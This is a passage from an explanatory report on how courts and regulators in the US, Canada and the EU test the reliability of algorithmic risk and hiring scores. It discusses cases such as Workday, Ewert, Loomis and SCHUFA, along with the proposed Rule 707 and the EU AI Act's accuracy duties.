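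Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the classes, and the other asks the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of them. The case concerns three features from two developers, trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so Workday says a court would have to examine the decisions job by job.

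That argument is partly sound, because one feature's effect at one employer is poor evidence about another feature elsewhere. But by the same reasoning, Workday couldn't use a favourable test at one employer to reassure the rest of its more than 11,500 customers. The experiment with biased recommendations also suggests that a recruiter's involvement doesn't rule out an effect from the scores.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because with only about one offer for every 13 applications, most people would report rejections whether or not a tool was biased. If bias cut one group's chance of an offer from 8% to 6%, its rejection rate would rise only from 92% to 94%. Detecting that difference would take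 thousands of applications and a careful comparison of similar jobs.

The plaintiffs' most serious weakness is that their expert has not analysed age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it. The May 2025 order had suggested estimating age from facts such as graduation year. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether any of the tools discriminate.

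### What the case could show about reliability

If the case goes to a full trial, it may show how much employers rely on the scores, whether the scores differ between groups, and whether a feature works the same way at different companies. This evidence would help employers decide how far to trust the tools.

Evidence of criterion validity is less likely to emerge. To establish disparate impact, the plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice, and prove that it caused the disparity. They don't have to show that they were qualified or would have done the job well. If they succeed on race or sex, federal law requires the defence to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which it usually does with a validity study.

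To defend against the age claim, the defendant only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. A court might accept comparing applicants' skills with a job posting as reasonable without any data on performance, and the Uniform Guidelines don't cover age discrimination. The age claim, which many people have already joined, is therefore the part of the case least likely to produce a validity study.

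The court could also reject the group claims because the applicants' situations differ too much, without deciding whether the tools are fair. Even if it found that the scores treat every group alike, employers still wouldn't know whether people labelled "strong" do the job better than people labelled "low".

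## What proof of reliability do courts and regulators require?

The Workday case may end without anyone having to prove that the software predicts job performance. *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a prisoner's lawsuit, dealt with proof of reliability more directly. The Supreme Court of Canada considered whether a prison service could keep using risk tools on Indigenous prisoners when it had never checked that the tools worked for them.

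Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada used five tools to assess psychopathy or the risk of reoffending, including VRAG and Static-99, the forerunner of STATIC-99R. Their developers had built and tested all five mostly on non-Indigenous people. The service considered scores from some of them when it set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted trips outside prison and decided whether to recommend parole.

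Ewert first complained in April 2000. Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* describes how the service first dismissed his concerns and later told him it was reviewing its tools. There is no evidence that it finished the review. In an internal email, one employee predicted that Ewert would win, "and rightly so", because such measures artificially inflated Indigenous prisoners' risk ratings. The service already avoided using another tool on Indigenous prisoners because of similar concerns.

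### Who had to prove what

Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. The government argued that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate, only better or worse at predicting. The court replied that the service must then take steps to rely on scores that predict well. The government also argued that the tools are objective. The court answered that if scientists can validate them, the service has all the more reason to make sure they are accurate.

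Ewert's expert was Stephen Hart, one of the psychologists who had calculated margins of error for single offenders. Hart testified that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people, at least to some degree, but could not say whether the difference was small enough to tolerate. A 2013 study suggested that one of the tools, a psychopathy checklist, predicted reoffending among Indigenous offenders. Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, saw no cultural bias. The trial judge gave her evidence little weight, partly because she had not disclosed that she helped create two of the tools.

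Ewert won at trial and lost on appeal. The appeal judges held that he had to show that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous people. Matychuk points out that only Ewert's opponent could produce the evidence he needed.

The Supreme Court disagreed with the appeal judges by seven votes to two. Ewert had to prove only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, which in practice meant showing that the service had some reason to doubt the scores. He could do that easily, because the service had known of the concern for years, research was feasible, and researchers in other countries had studied how some of the tools worked for cultural minorities. The court ruled that to keep using the tools, the service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous offenders, and by how much. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used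 them or stop.

The lack of research was enough for Ewert to win one claim, but his constitutional claims failed because they required proof that the tools were inaccurate. To show that using the tools was arbitrary, he had to prove that the scores had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk. A tool that predicts less well for one group can still meet that undemanding standard. To show discrimination, he needed evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, and nobody had any.

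The two dissenting judges agreed with the majority about the constitution but thought the duty of accuracy covered only record-keeping, so that the service had to record a prisoner's test score correctly but did not have to find out whether the test was any good. A prisoner who objected to a decision could ask a court to review it. That would have been little help to Ewert, whose earlier request for review had failed because the service said its research was still under way.

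The court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not ban the tools, cancel any decision based on them, set a deadline for the research or say how large a study had to be. Suppose 20% of non-Indigenous men in a risk category reoffend and 15% of Indigenous men do. If the service followed 100 Indigenous men from that category, their rate would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so the study could easily miss the 5-point difference. With 400 men, the uncertainty would be about 3.5 points.

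The service later began working with outside researchers on an assessment designed for Indigenous offenders. In 2022 Canada's Auditor General found that the service still placed Indigenous prisoners in maximum security more often than other prisoners. Staff decisions and differences in criminal records also affect that gap, so it does not show that the scores are wrong. Showing that would require comparing predictions with outcomes, which Ewert had been asking for since 2000.

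### Warnings instead of tests

Wisconsin's supreme court had faced a similar lack of evidence two years earlier and demanded much less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge referred to his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check a score's accuracy because its formula was secret, and that a sentence should be based on the individual, not on group statistics.

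The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings in any report that contained a score. The warnings had to state that the formula was secret, that some studies had raised concerns about race, that the tool was not designed for sentencing, and that nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population. They also had to state that the scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

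That last warning describes almost the same problem as in *Ewert*, but the Wisconsin court told judges that the research was missing, whereas the Canadian court told the prison service to do it. Such a warning doesn't help a judge much, because a judge who reads that the risk is 40% and that nobody has checked the figure locally can't tell whether the local rate is 25% or 55%. The warning about group data is accurate, but it applies equally to well-tested and badly tested tools, so it doesn't help a judge decide how much weight to give a score.

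The Wisconsin court had some reasons for its leniency. Loomis could check the facts behind his score, since they came from public records and his own answers. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, although that makes it hard to see why a judge needs the score.

### Scores that nobody can check

Secrecy mattered more in a lawsuit brought by a Houston teachers' union. The school district had bought software that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it used low scores as grounds for dismissal. The software company kept its method secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores.

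In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected the argument that teachers' scores were too inaccurate to use. The Constitution allows a government to use an imprecise measure if it is rationally related to a legitimate aim. But the judge allowed a trial on the claim that teachers could lose their jobs because of a mistake they had no way to discover. Each score depended on other teachers' scores, so teachers could not have checked their own score with only their own data. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

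The constitution therefore gave the teachers some protection against errors in calculation but hardly any against poor prediction. A teacher who confirmed that a score followed the formula would still not know whether the formula measured good teaching.

### From the group to the person in American evidence law

American courts have more detailed rules for expert witnesses at trial. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, distinguish two kinds of expert evidence. Framework evidence is a general finding, such as that 35% of men with a certain score reoffended. Diagnostic evidence applies a general finding to the case, as when an expert testifies that the defendant belongs in that category. They argue that courts should assess the two separately, because a researcher can have excellent evidence for a general finding but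 no tested method for deciding whether a particular person is an example of it.

OxRec's Dutch validation study was reasonable framework evidence, but the software errors made it faulty to apply the study's results to any particular man.

The Supreme Court set out the main test for scientific evidence in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Judges should consider whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether experts generally accept it. The list is flexible, and the court set no maximum error rate.

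It also didn't define "error rate". The tool in the 1,000-person example is wrong for 20% of all the people it scores, 12.5% of those without the outcome, and 50% of those it flags. A witness could truthfully give any of these as the error rate, but the 50% is the relevant one for a defendant who has been flagged.

Courts have sometimes accepted very high error rates. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), ten years before *Daubert*, the Supreme Court let psychiatrists testify in a death penalty case that a man would be violent in the future. The American Psychiatric Association had told the Court that such long-term predictions were wrong at least two times out of three. The majority thought cross-examination and opposing experts would expose bad predictions. That was optimistic even for human witnesses, and a lawyer can't cross-examine software.

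### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires anyone who offers expert testimony to show that it is probably based on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover a witness who runs a facial recognition program without knowing how it works and tells the jury the result. To close this gap, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707. It would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output presented without an expert.

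The committee's latest draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that show "a low rate of error". Its accompanying note advises judges to ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. This is much closer to what statisticians ask for than the warnings in *Loomis* are, but the note doesn't give a figure for a low rate of error or specify which error rate it means.

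Under the draft, judges should usually exclude the output of systems that nobody can explain. An expert can overcome this objection by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. A good enough track record could therefore replace an explanation, if a person appears in court to answer questions about it.

Rule 707 is still far from becoming law. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first version, with the Department of Justice opposed, and took comments until February 2026. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many thought the original term "machine-generated" was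 too broad.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but decided to consult technical experts before publishing it again. The consultation was due in October 2026, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, and was to cover whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

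Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, quotes the law professor Jeffrey Bellin as saying that the proposal did not survive public comment, which is true only of the first version. The committee kept the redraft for further study. Bellin agrees that there is a gap, because no existing rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He would fill it with hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement.

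Even if Rule 707 is adopted, it will not cover most of the risk scores discussed here. Courts use these scores to decide on bail, sentences and whether to end someone's probation, and the federal rules of evidence generally don't apply to those decisions. Evidence law therefore requires more proof of reliability for an AI system that identifies a suspect at trial than for one that helps determine how long the suspect stays in prison.

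### When is a score a decision?

European law instead regulates decisions according to how much they depend on the score. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. These decisions need a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorises them. The person must also have safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human reconsider the decision.

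SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. Someone who had been refused a loan demanded information about their score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made decisions, and the bank could say that its staff had made this one. If both were right, the strongest protections would not have applied to either company.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The rules on automated decisions therefore apply to a company that sells scores if its customers rely heavily on those scores in practice, even when a person formally approves each result.

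Criminal justice is subject to a separate EU directive with a similar restriction, so the ruling doesn't directly decide the status of a tool like OxRec. But it suggests that it would be useful to know what officers do when such a tool gives a high score and their own impression is good. A high rate of agreement between officers and the tool, such as the Dutch 78%, doesn't show this.

The SCHUFA ruling determines who has to provide safeguards, but it gives little guidance on how accurate a score must be. The regulation's preamble calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. The German law in the case was stricter, requiring a scientifically recognised statistical method, but the Court of Justice noted serious doubts about whether that law was compatible with the regulation.

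A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with secrecy. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how the procedure had used her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. Loomis had no such right. A similar procedure would have let a court or regulator examine COMPAS without making its formula public.

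### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act sets accuracy requirements for AI systems in high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and assessing whether someone will reoffend. Providers must test these systems before sale, using measures and thresholds that they set in advance to suit the purpose. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for and suit the place and setting where it will be used. The system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, and the instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. Providers must also keep monitoring performance after the sale.

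These duties cover many of the problems that the Dutch inspectors found. If the act covers tools like STABLE-2007, a provider that had to consider the place of use could hardly ignore that the tool had no Dutch validation. But the provider chooses the measure of accuracy, so the maker of the tool in the 1,000-person example could truthfully state that it is 80% accurate, even though flagging nobody would be at least as accurate. Technical standards may eventually rule this out. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider also checks its own compliance, with no outside examiner.

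The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than two weeks before that date because the technical standards and national bodies meant to support them were not ready. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products as a safety component must comply from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a company that sells a résumé ranker to European employers has no duty under the act to show that it predicts anything.

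Older systems may avoid the requirements for longer. The act as passed in 2024 exempted systems already in use unless their design changed significantly, though it required public authorities to make theirs comply by August 2030. The evidence on drift supports the opposite approach, since a model left unchanged for ten years is the one that most needs a new test.

The 2026 amendment also makes tests like the one in *Ewert* easier. Researchers need to know who belongs to an ethnic minority to test whether a tool works equally well for that group, but European law strictly limits the use of such data. Developers of any AI system may now use it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as deleting it afterwards. The amendment states that this testing is not required for systems that are not high-risk.

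### What medical regulators ask for

Medicine is the only field discussed here in which regulators routinely examine evidence before a prediction tool goes on sale. American and European requirements differ.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Usually, evidence that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale; more for new or high-risk products | A clinical evaluation, which an outside body checks for most diagnostic and treatment software |
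| After sale | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions; further studies for some products | A plan for collecting performance data, regular safety reports for most such software, and reports of serious incidents |
| Important exemption | Some software that supports a doctor's decision and lets the doctor review its reasoning | Software that a hospital develops and uses only itself, under certain conditions |

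The usual American route is weak for prediction models because a manufacturer can show that its software performs about as well as an earlier product without showing that either improves patients' health. A new model can also match an older one that has become less accurate. Injury reports are unlikely to reveal these problems, because a missed prediction rarely looks like a malfunction. If a model fails to warn of sepsis, staff see a patient who became ill without an alert, which also happens with good models.

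European rules require more monitoring, but the manufacturer specifies and justifies how much clinical evidence a product needs, and an outside body can reject the justification. PHREND, the German software for choosing multiple sclerosis drugs, received its certificate with only limited external validation, so the standard can't be very strict.

The exemptions cover many tools in daily use. In 2016 the US Congress exempted software that gives doctors recommendations, as long as the doctors can independently review the basis for those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration said in 2022 that this exemption did not cover software for urgent conditions such as sepsis, though in January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on some other decision-support software. The agency never reviewed the first Epic sepsis model. University of Michigan researchers tested it, though no law required them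 to.

The AI Act was meant to add duties to the European rules on medical devices. Under the 2026 amendment, the European Commission can limit these duties where product safety law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where. Manufacturers would then not have to prove the same thing twice, and the standard of accuracy for some medical AI would depend on rules written mainly for physical devices.

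Outside medicine, no federal agency in the United States approves predictive tools before they are sold. A company can sell a risk score to a court or a résumé ranker to an employer without showing anyone a validation study, and the question of proof arises only if somebody sues.

### Does any rule set a number?

None of these laws and rulings sets a general minimum number of cases or a maximum error rate for predictions about people. *Ewert* requires research but doesn't specify what the research must show. *Daubert* directs judges to consider the error rate but sets no limit on it, and the AI Act requires accuracy that is "appropriate". The Uniform Guidelines on hiring come closest to a numerical minimum because they usually require statistical significance, but a nearly useless tool can meet that requirement in a large enough study.

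Regulators do use numerical targets when they judge one product for one purpose. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a specialist. The manufacturer tested it on 900 patients in primary care. The targets, set in advance, were to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those without it. The software achieved 87% and 91%. This was an easier case than forecasting reoffending, because any disease was already present and experts could check every answer within weeks.

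There are good reasons not to write fixed accuracy thresholds into general laws. An error rate acceptable for eye screening would be far too high for deciding whom to detain, and a tool's positive predictive value changes with the base rate. A fixed threshold would also encourage vendors to test on whichever population makes it easiest to meet.

These reasons are weaker for the number of cases. A law could require every provider to publish how many people in its test had the outcome and how wide the confidence intervals were, without setting a minimum accuracy. The AI Act comes close to this by requiring stated accuracy levels, but an accuracy level without a margin of error can mislead. If the developers advertised the chest surgery score's AUC of 0.95 today, a court or regulator would have to rely on general words such as "reliable" or "appropriate" to argue that a test with eight deaths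 was too small.
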